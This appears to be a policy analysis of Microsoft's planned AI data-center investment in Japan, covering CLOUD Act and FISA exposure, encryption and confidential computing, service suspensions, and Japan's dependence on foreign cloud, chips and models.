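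Developers are increasingly building data centers near homes around Tokyo and Osaka. In Hino, in western Tokyo, residents want to stop three buildings planned by Mitsui Fudosan, the tallest 72 meters high. As of April, the company had not answered their questions about how much electricity the buildings would use and how much heat they would give off. News On Japan's *Why Data Centers Being Built Near Homes?* reports similar worries in Minoh, near Osaka, about noise and lost sunlight from two planned facilities.

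Some disputes have reached the courts. According to Jiji Press's *Data Centers on Rise in Japan (2)* (2026), Japan has no clear legal definition of a data center and no rules on where companies may build one, so local governments are writing their own rules on operators' duties to residents. Microsoft therefore faces no national ban on building near homes, but it also can't cite a national rule when neighbors object.

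### Which agents need to run in Japan?

For most office work, an AI agent's distance from its user hardly matters, even if the agent makes 40 calls. Tokyo is about 5,300 kilometers from Johor Bahru in Malaysia, where Microsoft is building a cloud region that will become its largest in Southeast Asia, according to Rojas (2026) in *Microsoft plans second Malaysia cloud region in Johor Bahru*. If each round trip adds a tenth of a second, 40 calls add four seconds. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, it needs nearly seven minutes just to write its output, so the user would not notice the extra four seconds.

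Running abroad may also be cheaper. CloudPrice ranks Japan East 46th of 58 Azure regions by price, with an average 63.6% above the cheapest region's. That comparison covers rented virtual machines, and AI models can have different prices, but the gap gives customers a reason to look elsewhere. In its survey of Asian regions, Microsoft itself advised companies not to lock themselves into a single region and promoted its newer ones as more cost-effective.

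Delay matters more when an agent talks to someone on the telephone. If the agent has to call the model five times before it replies, an extra half-second of silence will annoy the caller. A robot arm that has to react to a slipping cable can't wait for a response even from a data center in Osaka, so it needs a computer beside it. Some work needs no data center, such as the report writing that Japan Airlines cabin crew do with a company-provided tool that uses a small Microsoft model and works offline.

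Many companies, but far from all, have the other reasons to stay in Japan, such as a promise to a customer or the fear of cut cables. In IDC Japan's research, 46% of Japanese companies said sovereign AI, meaning AI they keep control of, was an important issue or one they were considering. Among large companies, 30% named digital sovereignty or compliance as a difficulty in adopting AI infrastructure, slightly fewer than named costs and returns or a lack of skilled staff.

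Growing use of agents therefore gives Microsoft a reason to build more data centers, but only some of the agents' work has to be done in Japan. The gearbox manufacturer could have one agent check its confidential drawings in Osaka while another searched public patents from Johor Bahru, and few of its engineers would know where each agent was running.

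## Does keeping data in Japan protect it from foreign law and foreign decisions?

Storing data in Japan does not keep it from American authorities if an American company can retrieve it. It also doesn't ensure that the Japanese owner can keep using the data, because a government or a supplier can stop a service without accessing any files. Encryption may prevent an American investigator from reading a manufacturer's drawings, but it can't stop Microsoft from closing the manufacturer's account.

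### The test in the CLOUD Act

The US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, during a dispute between the government and Microsoft over a customer's email stored on a server in Ireland. Investigators in a drug case had obtained a warrant for the email, but Microsoft refused to bring it to the United States and asked the court to cancel the warrant. The court declined and held the company in contempt, according to the Second Circuit's *Microsoft v. U.S.* opinion. The Second Circuit sided with Microsoft in July 2016. The government appealed to the Supreme Court, but the new act made the case moot.

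The act added one sentence to an older law on stored communications, requiring providers to preserve or disclose a customer's communications and records "within such provider's possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains how the U.S. Department of Justice interprets that sentence.

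The law applies to companies that let people send messages and to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. Azure offers both storage and processing, so the law applies whether the gearbox manufacturer uses it to keep drawings or to run an AI model on them. Having a website does not by itself make the manufacturer a provider.

A provider must also be subject to US jurisdiction, as Microsoft is. A foreign company can be too if it has deliberately done enough business in the United States, which courts decide case by case. Japanese ownership therefore does not fully protect data, though US jurisdiction would be hard to establish over a company that sells only to customers in Japan.

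Control is the hardest part of the test to apply. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) says that control replaces location as the deciding factor. The Justice Department takes its explanation of control from the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty to which Japan also belongs. Under that explanation, a company controls data held elsewhere if it can "freely control production of the data" from the country that issued the order. American courts in civil cases have disagreed about whether control requires a legal right to obtain the data or only the practical ability to do so.

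Storing data in Japan does not in itself protect it from a foreign legal order, because the order goes to the company. If Microsoft's staff can retrieve a file over a network, nobody has to search a data center in Saitama.

The Justice Department argues that this was always the law and that many other countries claim the same power. Daskal (2026), a lawyer who used to work at the Justice Department and the White House, agrees in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* that people have wrongly described the act as a new surveillance power, since it didn't change the standards for obtaining data. The point is fair, but a Japanese customer with files on Azure is equally exposed whether the power dates from 2018 or 1986.

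### Warrants and objections

Investigators would normally need a warrant to read the drawings. A judge must find probable cause to believe that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. The warrant must also describe what investigators may take, so it can't authorize bulk collection.

Investigators can get records about the customer more easily. Under the statute in govinfo's *Title 18*, a court can order a provider to disclose them if investigators show reasonable grounds to believe they are relevant to an ongoing criminal case. A subpoena is enough for names, payment details, network addresses and session times. Investigators do not have to tell the customer they have received any of these records. Azure's logs of who signed in and when therefore have less legal protection than the drawings.

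Justice Department policy is to ask a business for its own data first, if that is practical and would not harm the investigation. If prosecutors go to Microsoft instead, Microsoft can tell the manufacturer unless a judge forbids it. The department also says it does not use these orders to take foreign trade secrets for the benefit of American companies. But asking the customer first is only a policy, and Daskal wants Congress to write it into law.

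Microsoft can ask a court to cancel an order that is invalid or too broad. The CLOUD Act added an objection for cases where two countries' laws conflict. A provider has 14 days to raise it, and must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and that disclosure could break the foreign country's law. The judge then weighs factors such as the importance of the evidence, the foreign government's interests, the penalties the provider would face and whether investigators could get the data another way. Until the judge rules, the provider must preserve the data but usually doesn't have to hand it over.

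The special objection is available only if the foreign country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States in force. Japan has none.

### What an agreement would change

The U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* page lists agreements or negotiations with Britain, Australia, Canada and the European Union, but none with Japan. Daskal reported in March 2026 that only the British and Australian agreements were in place and that talks with Canada and the European Union had stalled.

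Without an agreement, Microsoft could still ask an American court to respect Japanese law. The Justice Department expects courts to balance the two countries' interests under older legal principles. It also says prosecutors could narrow their request or use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks the other to collect the evidence. The United States and Japan have such a treaty, which keeps Japanese authorities involved. CISTEC, a Japanese center for security export controls, noted in 2024 that this process is slow.

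An agreement would remove Japanese legal obstacles to qualifying American orders in serious criminal cases, and American obstacles to Japanese orders, so it would not simply shield Japanese data. Japanese police would probably gain a lot, because American companies hold much of the evidence they want. Microsoft would gain the special objection, and Japan could try to negotiate a ban on targeting its residents. *ガバメントアクセスに焦点を当てた DFFT の具体化に向けた有志国間連携の在り方* (藤井 and 室町, 2024) presents such agreements as a way for like-minded countries to make cross-border access work while limiting it.

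Britain's use of its agreement is less encouraging. According to Daskal, Britain relied on it to support a demand that Apple decrypt data, although the act says these agreements can't create new duties to decrypt.

### Intelligence collection is separate

The CLOUD Act concerns criminal investigations. American intelligence agencies have used another law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. Michigan Public (2026) reported that they target hundreds of thousands of people a year. A court approves the program annually but does not approve each target.

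Hamamoto (2026) points out in *Which Government Can Reach Your Data Abroad?* that the group Congress allowed the agencies to target includes Japanese companies operating in Japan. Hamamoto works for a Japanese company that sells AI services and wants more processing to take place in Japan, but he quotes the law accurately on this point.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. Orders already in force last until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*. Hamamoto estimates that they will expire around March 2027, a year after the FISA court's last reported authorization. A gearbox manufacturer is an unlikely target for surveillance, but ministries and defense suppliers are more likely targets.

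### Four places to keep the same drawings

If the manufacturer keeps its drawings in Azure's Japan East region, Microsoft can still retrieve them, and an American warrant can require it to hand them over. The situation is the same as in the Irish case, except that the data is in Japan. Putting a Japanese subsidiary in charge of the data center would help only if the American parent could no longer retrieve the files.

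When Sakura's GPUs are managed through Azure, protection from foreign law could differ from file to file. Microsoft would control any originals in Azure storage. Sakura would hold the working copy on its own machines, and a court would have to decide whether Microsoft could obtain it. That depends on how Azure connects to those machines, which the two companies have not publicly described in detail. If Azure can only send jobs and receive progress reports, Microsoft has a good argument that it doesn't control the copy. The argument is much weaker if Azure can run any command on Sakura's machines. Microsoft could also have to disclose any prompts and answers that it keeps after they pass through Azure.

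French companies have separated themselves from Microsoft more thoroughly. Bleu, a joint venture between Orange and Capgemini, uses Azure technology but runs the cloud itself and controls administrators' access. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University brief, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) describe such arrangements as a "shield" that blocks foreign data requests. They consider Amazon's European cloud a weaker shield because, although staff living in the European Union run it, Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries.

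Even the French arrangement may not fully block American law, because an American court could ask whether Microsoft, as the software supplier, had kept some practical control. That question would be harder to avoid under the Japanese plan, since Microsoft would still run Azure itself.

The manufacturer could instead encrypt its drawings and keep the only key on its own hardware. A key managed in Azure's key store would still be on Microsoft's systems. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep keys outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw access at any time. With the key outside its cloud, Microsoft could disclose only encrypted files, and the CLOUD Act gives investigators no new power to make it decrypt them.

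This strongly protects drawings that nobody is using. But if the manufacturer loses the key, it loses the drawings, and if its key hardware goes offline, its engineers can't work. According to Hamamoto, Amazon warns that for most customers of its own similar service, the increased risk of delays and outages will exceed the security benefit. Amazon has little reason to exaggerate these risks, since it sells the service.

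The clearest case is a disconnected system on the manufacturer's premises. Microsoft wrote the software but holds none of the drawings, so it has nothing to disclose unless the manufacturer sends it files or logs when asking for support. American investigators could still approach the manufacturer directly, and if it has a factory or sales office in the United States, an American court may be able to order it to hand over documents stored in Japan, whichever cloud it uses.

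### Why a GPU needs readable data

Holding the key protects the drawings in storage, but the manufacturer also wants an AI model to check them. The model turns a drawing into numbers and multiplies them by its weights. Good encryption makes the drawing look random, so multiplying the encrypted version would produce nonsense. The GPU therefore needs a decrypted copy, as it does of any prompt. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate with encrypted data, but it requires so much extra computation that companies rarely use it for large models.

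Confidential computing, which Sakura and Acompany tested in June 2026, hides that copy from the operator's administrators. This protection depends largely on a signed report that the manufacturer's key server checks before it releases the decryption key. The report includes a measurement of the software that will handle the drawing, and the hardware signs the report with a key that the chipmaker built in.

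This also matters legally, because a provider that can't read the drawing during processing has only encrypted data to hand over. If a government ordered Microsoft to install software that copied the drawings, the measurement would change and the key server should withhold the key. But software changes often, and a manufacturer that automatically accepts every update Microsoft signs would lose much of this protection.

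The manufacturer also has to trust the chipmakers, which in Sakura's test were Nvidia and Intel, both American, and anyone who can open the server. In October 2025, American university researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they extracted secrets from the protected memory of Intel and AMD processors by attaching equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access, so the risk depends partly on who runs the building. Microsoft's staff would not automatically have that access on Sakura's premises.

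### What Microsoft can promise

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux replied under oath that he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened.

An American company can't promise to disobey a valid American order, so he could hardly have answered differently, and his answer would have been the same for data stored in Osaka.

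Meinhardt and colleagues reached the same view in July 2026, writing that Microsoft and Amazon had implicitly, and in some cases explicitly, admitted that their sovereignty controls do not remove exposure to US jurisdiction. Chang reported this Stanford warning the same month. The researchers cite as evidence promises that both companies made to European customers, including compensation if they disclose data in breach of European privacy law. A company would not offer compensation for disclosures it knew to be impossible, but the promises are not evidence of how often such disclosures happen.

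Microsoft's record suggests that US authorities rarely make it disclose business customers' data stored abroad. In its twice-yearly reports, Microsoft discloses receiving tens of thousands of law enforcement requests a year worldwide, mostly for consumer accounts. It has reported very few US warrants that made it hand over content that a foreign business customer stored outside the United States. However, these are Microsoft's own figures, and US law allows it to report intelligence orders only in broad ranges.

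Microsoft's standard data protection terms also promise that it will try to redirect investigators to the customer, and that it will notify the customer of an order unless the law forbids it. The company accepted a finding of contempt so that it could keep fighting the Irish warrant in court. In 2016 it sued the US government over orders that stopped it from telling customers about searches. It dropped the case the next year after the Justice Department generally limited such orders to one year.

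This is decent evidence that Microsoft does not hand over business data casually. But its best argument in the Irish case was that the data was stored abroad, and Congress has since changed the law so that this argument no longer works.

### What Japanese privacy law adds

Japan's privacy law protects information about people, so it does not cover a drawing of a gearbox. It may cover recordings of the factory floor if they show identifiable workers.

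Even then, storing the recordings on a foreign company's cloud may not count as giving them to a third party. An official of Japan's privacy regulator explained the test at a 2023 seminar run by JIPDEC, a Japanese data protection organization. The rules on third parties do not apply if the contract says the cloud company will not handle the personal data and suitable access controls are in place. The customer must still take security measures. If the cloud company handles the data, the customer must follow the third-party rules, including extra ones for recipients abroad.

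The law allows a company to disclose personal data without consent if the disclosure is based on "laws and regulations". According to Hamamoto, the cabinet told parliament in June 2019 that this phrase covers only Japanese laws. A company could therefore break Japanese law by obeying an American order, or American law by refusing it. When asked for a remedy, the cabinet said it would respond appropriately to individual circumstances.

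This at least lets Microsoft show an American judge that the laws conflict, but the judge can still enforce the order. The European Union has a stronger rule, under which foreign orders for personal data have legal force only if they rest on an international agreement. Even so, an American court can still force a company to break one law or the other.

Japanese law makes it easier for Japanese investigators to obtain data than for foreign ones. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, advises companies that they can answer inquiries from Japanese police and prosecutors without consent, and that they generally should.

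The commission also publishes reports on foreign countries' laws to help companies that send personal data abroad. In its report on the United States, it identified no government-access system that might seriously affect people's rights, whereas in its report on China it named three laws. Hamamoto found that the US report mentions neither the CLOUD Act nor the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A company that read only this report would therefore miss the two American laws most relevant to its data. The report relies on information from October 2021, and the commission warns that its survey was not exhaustive.

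### When the service stops but the data stays

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

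The US government treated the matter as export control, and an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic believed the government was responding to a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and thought the response was excessive. The government lifted the ban at the end of the month.

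Nobody had to disclose any customer's data. A company in Osaka that had built a product on Fable 5 would have lost the model for more than two weeks even if it had kept every file in Japan and held its own encryption keys.

The episode led European politicians to say that the United States had a "kill switch" for technology. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to dispute this, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. His cable of 16 July called the story exaggerated and said there was no government "magic button". Rubio is right that a temporary ban on two models is far from switching off a country's cloud computing, but people were worried because the government had made an American company withdraw a product from customers in allied countries within hours.

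Sanctions can also stop a service. President Trump authorized sanctions on the International Criminal Court in February 2025, and his administration imposed them on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many people took this to mean that Microsoft had cut off the court.

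Microsoft denied that, saying it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Its statement confirms that Khan lost his account but does not make clear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

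The sanctions targeted particular people, so an ordinary Japanese manufacturer faces little risk from a similar measure. But citizens of US allies are not exempt. In August 2025 the United States also sanctioned a French judge and a Canadian judge at the court.

Decisions made outside the US government can also cut off a customer's services. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. In September 2025 Microsoft itself decided to disable some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry because it found evidence that the unit had broken its terms against mass surveillance.

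Microsoft has promised to contest in court any order to suspend its services in Europe, but its April 2026 commitments to Japan did not include a matching promise. In August, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, proposed in *US-Japan Technology Prosperity Deal* (2026) that the US and Japanese governments say they intend not to interrupt each other's lawful access to commercial technology. If a specific security threat made an interruption unavoidable, they would try to keep it narrow and brief and to give advance notice. This would be a political commitment with an exception for national security, so it probably wouldn't have prevented the June order, though it might have given Japan some warning.

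If Microsoft suspended the gearbox manufacturer's account, a disconnected system or a separate sign-in from Sakura would keep some of the work going. For most companies, though, the cheapest precaution is to keep a recent copy of their files and model weights outside Microsoft's systems, in a format that other software can read. They can copy the weights of a model they trained themselves, but not those of Fable 5, because Anthropic does not give them to customers.

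## Does the investment reduce Japan's dependence on foreign technology?

Microsoft's investment will probably make Japan less dependent on data centers abroad and more dependent on Azure. A company that moves its AI work from Singapore to Osaka relies less on undersea cables, but it still needs Microsoft's software, Nvidia's chips and often an American AI model. This dependence matters more the more suddenly Japan could lose any of them and the longer it would take to find a replacement.

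### Who supplies each layer?

| Layer | Supplier under Microsoft's plan | How hard it is to replace | What the pledge changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Japanese landowners and power companies, which burn mostly imported fuel | Very hard, because power lines take years to build | Data centers need more of both |
| Buildings | Microsoft or its landlords, plus SoftBank and Sakura for their own GPUs | Possible within a few years, at high cost | Japan gets more data centers, mostly under Microsoft's control |
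| Chips | Mainly Nvidia | No full substitute exists, but installed chips keep working | Japan gets more chips from the same supplier |
| Cloud software | Microsoft | Anything from weeks to years, depending on how customers build their systems | More customers rely on Azure |
| AI models | Mostly American companies, with some Japanese and open models | Fairly easy for routine work, hard for the most demanding | Customers get easier access to foreign models and perhaps more GPUs for training Japanese ones |
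| Skilled staff | Japanese employers, with training from Microsoft | Slow, though many skills carry over to other clouds | More people learn AI skills, largely on Microsoft's products |

Japan would feel the loss of Azure much sooner than the loss of Nvidia's GPUs. If Microsoft stopped running Azure for Japanese customers, they could lose their systems the same day. If the United States stopped exporting the GPUs to Japan, those already in Osaka could run for years, and the shortage would grow gradually as demand rose and old chips failed. Cloud software is therefore the riskiest layer, and it is also where the pledge adds most to Japan's reliance.

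Customers can limit this dependence by writing software that is easier to move to another cloud. If the gearbox manufacturer writes its drawing checker to run in containers, a standard format for moving programs between machines, it could probably switch to Sakura's cloud within weeks. If it builds the checker on Azure's own databases, sign-in system and agent tools, it will have to rewrite much of the program before switching.

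Data center buildings are less of a worry. Foreign investors have paid for most of the big data centers around Tokyo, according to *Japan's Digital Deficit Raises Sovereignty Concerns*, an essay on Nippon.com. But if Microsoft left Japan, its buildings would remain, and another company could buy them, with their power supply and cooling, and install its own machines.

Chips are the hardest layer to replace. Nvidia designs its GPUs in the United States, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Japan therefore depends on American export policy and on peace around Taiwan, whether customers rent the chips from Microsoft, SoftBank or Sakura. Japan has some bargaining power because chipmakers everywhere need Japanese materials and equipment, such as Tokyo Electron's machines for coating silicon wafers.

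The Japanese company Preferred Networks designs its own AI processors and rents them out through a cloud service. Asia Times reported that it plans to launch its next generation of processors in 2027 and then test robots with Toyota in jobs that need fast inference. If the tests go well, Japanese companies might rely less on Nvidia to run models, though training the largest ones is harder.

The Decoder reported that even large Japanese companies increasingly rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or the Chinese company Alibaba. Some Japanese models are also built on foreign ones. In July 2026 Nvidia (2026) listed Japanese companies and research institutions that were building specialized models with its open Nemotron models. A company that has downloaded an open model can keep using it whatever the developer does, but it still depends on the developer for the next version.

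### What Japan gains

Japanese companies benefit a good deal from foreign digital services, and better access to them is the strongest argument for the pledge. *Gains from Digital Services Imports in Japan*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, includes a 2024 survey of 600 Japanese firms. All of them used at least one foreign digital service, and 31% called such services extremely valuable. Some 47% expected their production costs to rise by more than 10% if foreign services became unavailable, and 17% expected a rise of more than 40%.

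CSIS uses these answers to argue for open digital trade, and they support that argument well. They also measure dependence, because a supplier has a lot of power over a customer whose costs would rise by 40% without it. A quarter of the firms said Japan had no similar services.

The Nippon.com essay argues that Japan should use the best foreign services now while investing in a few domestic fields that matter for economic security. Fewer than half of Japanese companies were actively working to adopt generative AI, and waiting for Japanese products would delay adoption further. But the essay also describes how each new user makes a large platform more attractive to the next. Customers who adopt Azure today therefore make it harder for a Japanese cloud to catch up later.

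The pledge could help domestic operators directly. Sakura needs customers for its new GPUs, and Microsoft already sells to nearly all of Japan's largest companies, many of which Sakura would struggle to reach with its own sales staff. However, Microsoft has not announced a commitment to buy GPU time from either partner, so the extra revenue is only a possibility.

Training engineers has mixed effects on Japan's dependence. Engineers who learn to manage a large AI training run on Azure can apply most of that knowledge at Sakura or SoftBank, and Japan badly needs them. But a company with a thousand employees trained on Azure has a good reason to buy more Azure. The five companies that will train a million engineers with Microsoft include Fujitsu, NEC and NTT Data, which build computer systems for much of Japanese industry, so their habits will influence what many other companies buy.

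### Who keeps the customer?

Sakura's customers would work in Azure, so Microsoft would probably bill them. Microsoft would learn what customers wanted and what they would pay, while Sakura might learn little more than how heavily its GPUs were used.

Sakura would depend on Microsoft much as a hotel depends on a booking site, which fills empty rooms but also sets the commission and can send guests to other hotels. Microsoft also competes with Sakura. Once GPUs are less scarce, it could steer customers toward its own GPUs in Tokyo or Osaka, unless its contract with Sakura prevents that.

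The partners can protect themselves by continuing to sell GPU time directly to most of their customers, so that Azure remains an extra sales channel. If Azure becomes the main one, Microsoft will largely control their prices and their access to customers.

### What the digital trade deficit counts

Japan pays far more for foreign digital services than it earns from selling its own abroad. Kugo (2026), an economist at Japan's Institute for International Monetary Affairs, used Finance Ministry and Bank of Japan data to put the deficit at ¥6.7 trillion in 2025, slightly less than in 2024. The Japan Times (2025) reported a preliminary figure of ¥6.65 trillion for 2024, more than three times the deficit in 2014.

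The Finance Ministry's measure, which The Japan Times (2024) described, combines three kinds of trade:

- **Telecommunications, computer and information services.** This includes cloud services such as Azure and AI services such as ChatGPT. The deficit was ¥2.4 trillion in 2025.
- **Professional and management consulting.** Most of this is online advertising, and the deficit was ¥2.5 trillion.
- **Copyright fees.** These cover music and video as well as software such as Windows, and account for roughly the remaining ¥1.8 trillion.

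The category that includes cloud computing therefore makes up only about a third of the deficit. Japan can also afford the deficit. Spending by foreign tourists held the whole services deficit to ¥3.44 trillion, and the overall current account surplus was a record ¥32.2 trillion, according to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's 2026 trade white paper.

CSIS argues that people exaggerate the problem. By its narrower measure, which covers only the first category, the deficit was 0.27% of Japan's economy in 2023. CSIS also points out that exports have grown faster than imports. That is true in percentage terms, but exports started so low that the gap still widened from $2.9 billion in 2010 to $11.9 billion in 2023. More recently, Kugo found signs that the digital deficit had stopped growing, partly because Japan's earnings from computer services rose to ¥2.2 trillion in 2025. The weak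 yen accounts for some of that rise.

AI could increase the deficit again. According to a calculation in the Nippon.com essay, if 30 million more people in Japan each paid ¥3,000 a month for foreign AI services, more than ¥1 trillion a year would leave the country.

But the digital deficit is a poor measure of dependence, and Microsoft's new data centers will make it less accurate. If the gearbox manufacturer spends ¥100 million a year on GPU time from a company in Singapore, nearly all of that counts as an imported service. If it buys the time from Microsoft in Osaka, some of the money goes to Japanese staff, builders and power companies. Much of the rest still leaves Japan, but it can appear elsewhere in the accounts. GPUs count as imported goods, and the profits Microsoft sends home count as investment income. Only payments for software and services from the American parent would still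 add to the digital deficit.

The deficit could therefore shrink while the manufacturer needed Microsoft as much as before. Sumitomo Corporation Global Research (2026) notes that the spread of generative AI and shifts in where companies put data centers are already changing what makes up the deficit. A smaller deficit would be weak evidence that the pledge had reduced dependence, though a Japanese politician could easily cite it as proof.

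### SoftBank's Oracle cloud and Sakura's own

Japan has alternatives to Azure, but each still depends on foreign technology somewhere.

| | Partner GPUs through Azure | SoftBank's Oracle-based cloud | Sakura's own cloud | Domestic model project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines | SoftBank or Sakura | SoftBank | Sakura | Noetra, a company led by SoftBank |
| Who deals with the customer | Mainly Microsoft | SoftBank | Sakura or its resellers | Noetra, as supplier of the model |
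| Cloud software | American | American | Japanese | Partly American |
| Chips | American | American | American | American |
| AI models | The customer's choice | SoftBank's Sarashina, among others | Japanese and foreign | Japanese |

SoftBank built its Cloud PF Type A on Oracle Alloy, a package that lets other companies run Oracle's cloud technology under their own names. According to SoftBank (2025), customers can use more than 200 Oracle services in SoftBank's Japanese data centers, and SoftBank combines Oracle's system for managing encryption keys with its own.

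This gives SoftBank more control than it would have as a GPU supplier to Azure. SoftBank signs the contracts, sets the prices and operates the cloud. But Oracle writes the software, so SoftBank depends on it for new functions and security fixes. The two companies' announcement did not cover how long the cloud could run safely without those updates, which matters to customers worried about American decisions.

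Sakura's cloud reduces this dependence further because Sakura developed the management software itself. The Digital Agency sees the cloud as a way to build core systems of the government's AI with Japanese technology. "Japanese technology" describes the software and the models in the agency's trial better than the hardware. The agency did not identify the chips, but the GPUs that Sakura rents to other customers come from Nvidia.

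Sakura's cloud is the best of the cloud services discussed here for surviving a sudden cutoff, because no foreign company manages it from day to day and its American chips would keep working. But it has fewer functions than Azure, and a ministry or manufacturer that needs the missing ones may reasonably accept the extra risk of using Azure.

### The ¥1 trillion model project

On 30 June 2026, the Japanese government chose Noetra, a company led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, to develop a Japanese AI model for robots and other machines. The government has committed up to ¥1 trillion over five years, compared with about ¥1.6 trillion for Microsoft's whole pledge. It will provide ¥387.3 billion in the first year, and later funding depends on progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*).

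Noetra has 44 investors, including the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa. It plans to develop a reasoning model first, then one that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028. By fiscal 2030 it hopes to have AI that understands physical space well enough to work in the real world.

Hironobu Tamba, Noetra's president, told Asia Times that if a foreign model controlled a production line, a change in foreign law or international relations could cut off access and shut the factory down. His worry is reasonable, since an American order had cut off Anthropic's customers from two models that same month.

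Noetra could largely remove that risk. NEDO, the state agency that funds the work, promises in its project summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, to release the models' weights within Japan while the project is still running. A manufacturer that copied the weights onto its own computers could keep its robots working without permission from Washington, Microsoft or Noetra.

Tamba is also a senior vice president at SoftBank, and in April he promoted the Oracle-based service as a cloud "with data sovereignty". His warning about foreign models also applies to foreign cloud software. A factory that ran Noetra's model only through an American company's cloud could still lose access to the model.

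Noetra will train its first models on computers run by Japanese operators. It plans to start building its own site in April 2027, and the site should open in June 2028. Nvidia will supply 27,500 GPUs, 13,750 CPUs, the network that connects them and the reference design for the 140-megawatt system (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia also expects Japanese developers to use Noetra's models alongside Nvidia's own models and software, so the project could make Japan more dependent on foreign technology, even though it is intended to do the opposite.

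Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told an audience in Tokyo that "Japan should not outsource its national intellectual capital", according to an event report by GENIAC (2026), a government program for generative AI. He was there partly to announce that Nvidia would provide the platform. His advice makes sense if it refers to factory data and models, and following it would not threaten Nvidia's sales because Japan would still have to buy the chips.

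Shinya Kato, an analyst at IDC Japan, describes the same division in IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026). He writes that Japan has entrusted control over computing to Nvidia while trying to keep ownership of its field data and the models it builds from that data. Kato places the arrangement somewhere between independence and subordination, and thinks people should worry more about whether Noetra can produce something useful.

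His main doubt is whether the 44 companies will share their best data, since many of them compete and their factory records are trade secrets. They may also want such different things from the model that it suits none of them. If Noetra's model is mediocre, manufacturers will keep using foreign ones, and owning a domestic alternative would give Japan little protection.

Officials have kept the aim fairly narrow. Ryosei Akazawa, the minister of economy, trade and industry, wants to use data from fields where Japan has unusual experience, such as elder care, disaster response and the decommissioning of the Fukushima nuclear plant. Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, said at the Tokyo event that Japan still struggled to compete with the world's most advanced models. Even if Noetra succeeds with robots, Japanese office workers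 and programmers will probably keep using American AI.

Takaichi told the same audience that reliance on foreign AI had "posed challenges" for development in Japan, three months after she had praised Microsoft's plan. The two positions are compatible if Japan buys foreign computing for most purposes and funds its own models for uses where suddenly losing access would stop factories.

The alternatives are also linked through SoftBank, which is a partner of both Microsoft and Oracle and a core member of Noetra. If SoftBank ran into financial or technical trouble, all three projects could suffer at once.

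### Are several American suppliers safer than one?

Other American companies are also spending heavily on data centers in Japan. In January 2024 Amazon said it would invest ¥2.26 trillion in its Tokyo and Osaka cloud regions by 2027, which is more in yen than Microsoft's pledge. In April 2024 Oracle promised to invest more than $8 billion over ten years. Google opened its first Japanese data center in 2023, in Inzai, near Tokyo, as part of a ¥100 billion investment plan.

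This competition helps customers negotiate prices and protects them against one company's technical failures or business decisions. It offers much less protection against a US government decision, which could affect all four companies.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each American supplier has a 1% chance per year of cutting off a customer for its own reasons, and there is a 0.5% chance per year that Washington orders all of them to do so. A customer with one American supplier has about a 1.5% risk of losing it each year. With two, the risk of losing both is about 0.51%, because the chance that both cut the customer off independently is only 0.01%. A third American supplier barely helps, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from Washington.

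If the second supplier is a Japanese company that the order does not affect, the risk of losing both suppliers falls to about 0.015%. The real figure would be higher because an earthquake near Tokyo could damage both companies' data centers. But one Japanese backup protects against such an order better than several extra American ones.

A backup has to be ready to take over, with working software and reserved GPUs, and few companies will pay for that. Two suppliers may also share a building, because Oracle has installed equipment in Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's data centers to provide database services.

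### What Mistral got from Microsoft

Three and a half months after its pledge in Japan, Microsoft made a similar arrangement in Europe with Mistral, a French AI company. Dastin reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, that Azure customers will be able to develop software using Mistral's data centers in France. As in Japan, a local company provides the GPUs, Microsoft connects it to customers, and Nvidia designs the chips.

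Mistral, however, got a much firmer commitment than Sakura, which had only an agreement to study a service. Microsoft (2026) and Mistral jointly announced a multibillion-dollar agreement under which Microsoft will use part of Mistral's new capacity, which includes thousands of Nvidia's latest GPUs. Mistral can plan around the money Microsoft has agreed to spend, and perhaps borrow against it, while Sakura has to guess how many Azure customers will come.

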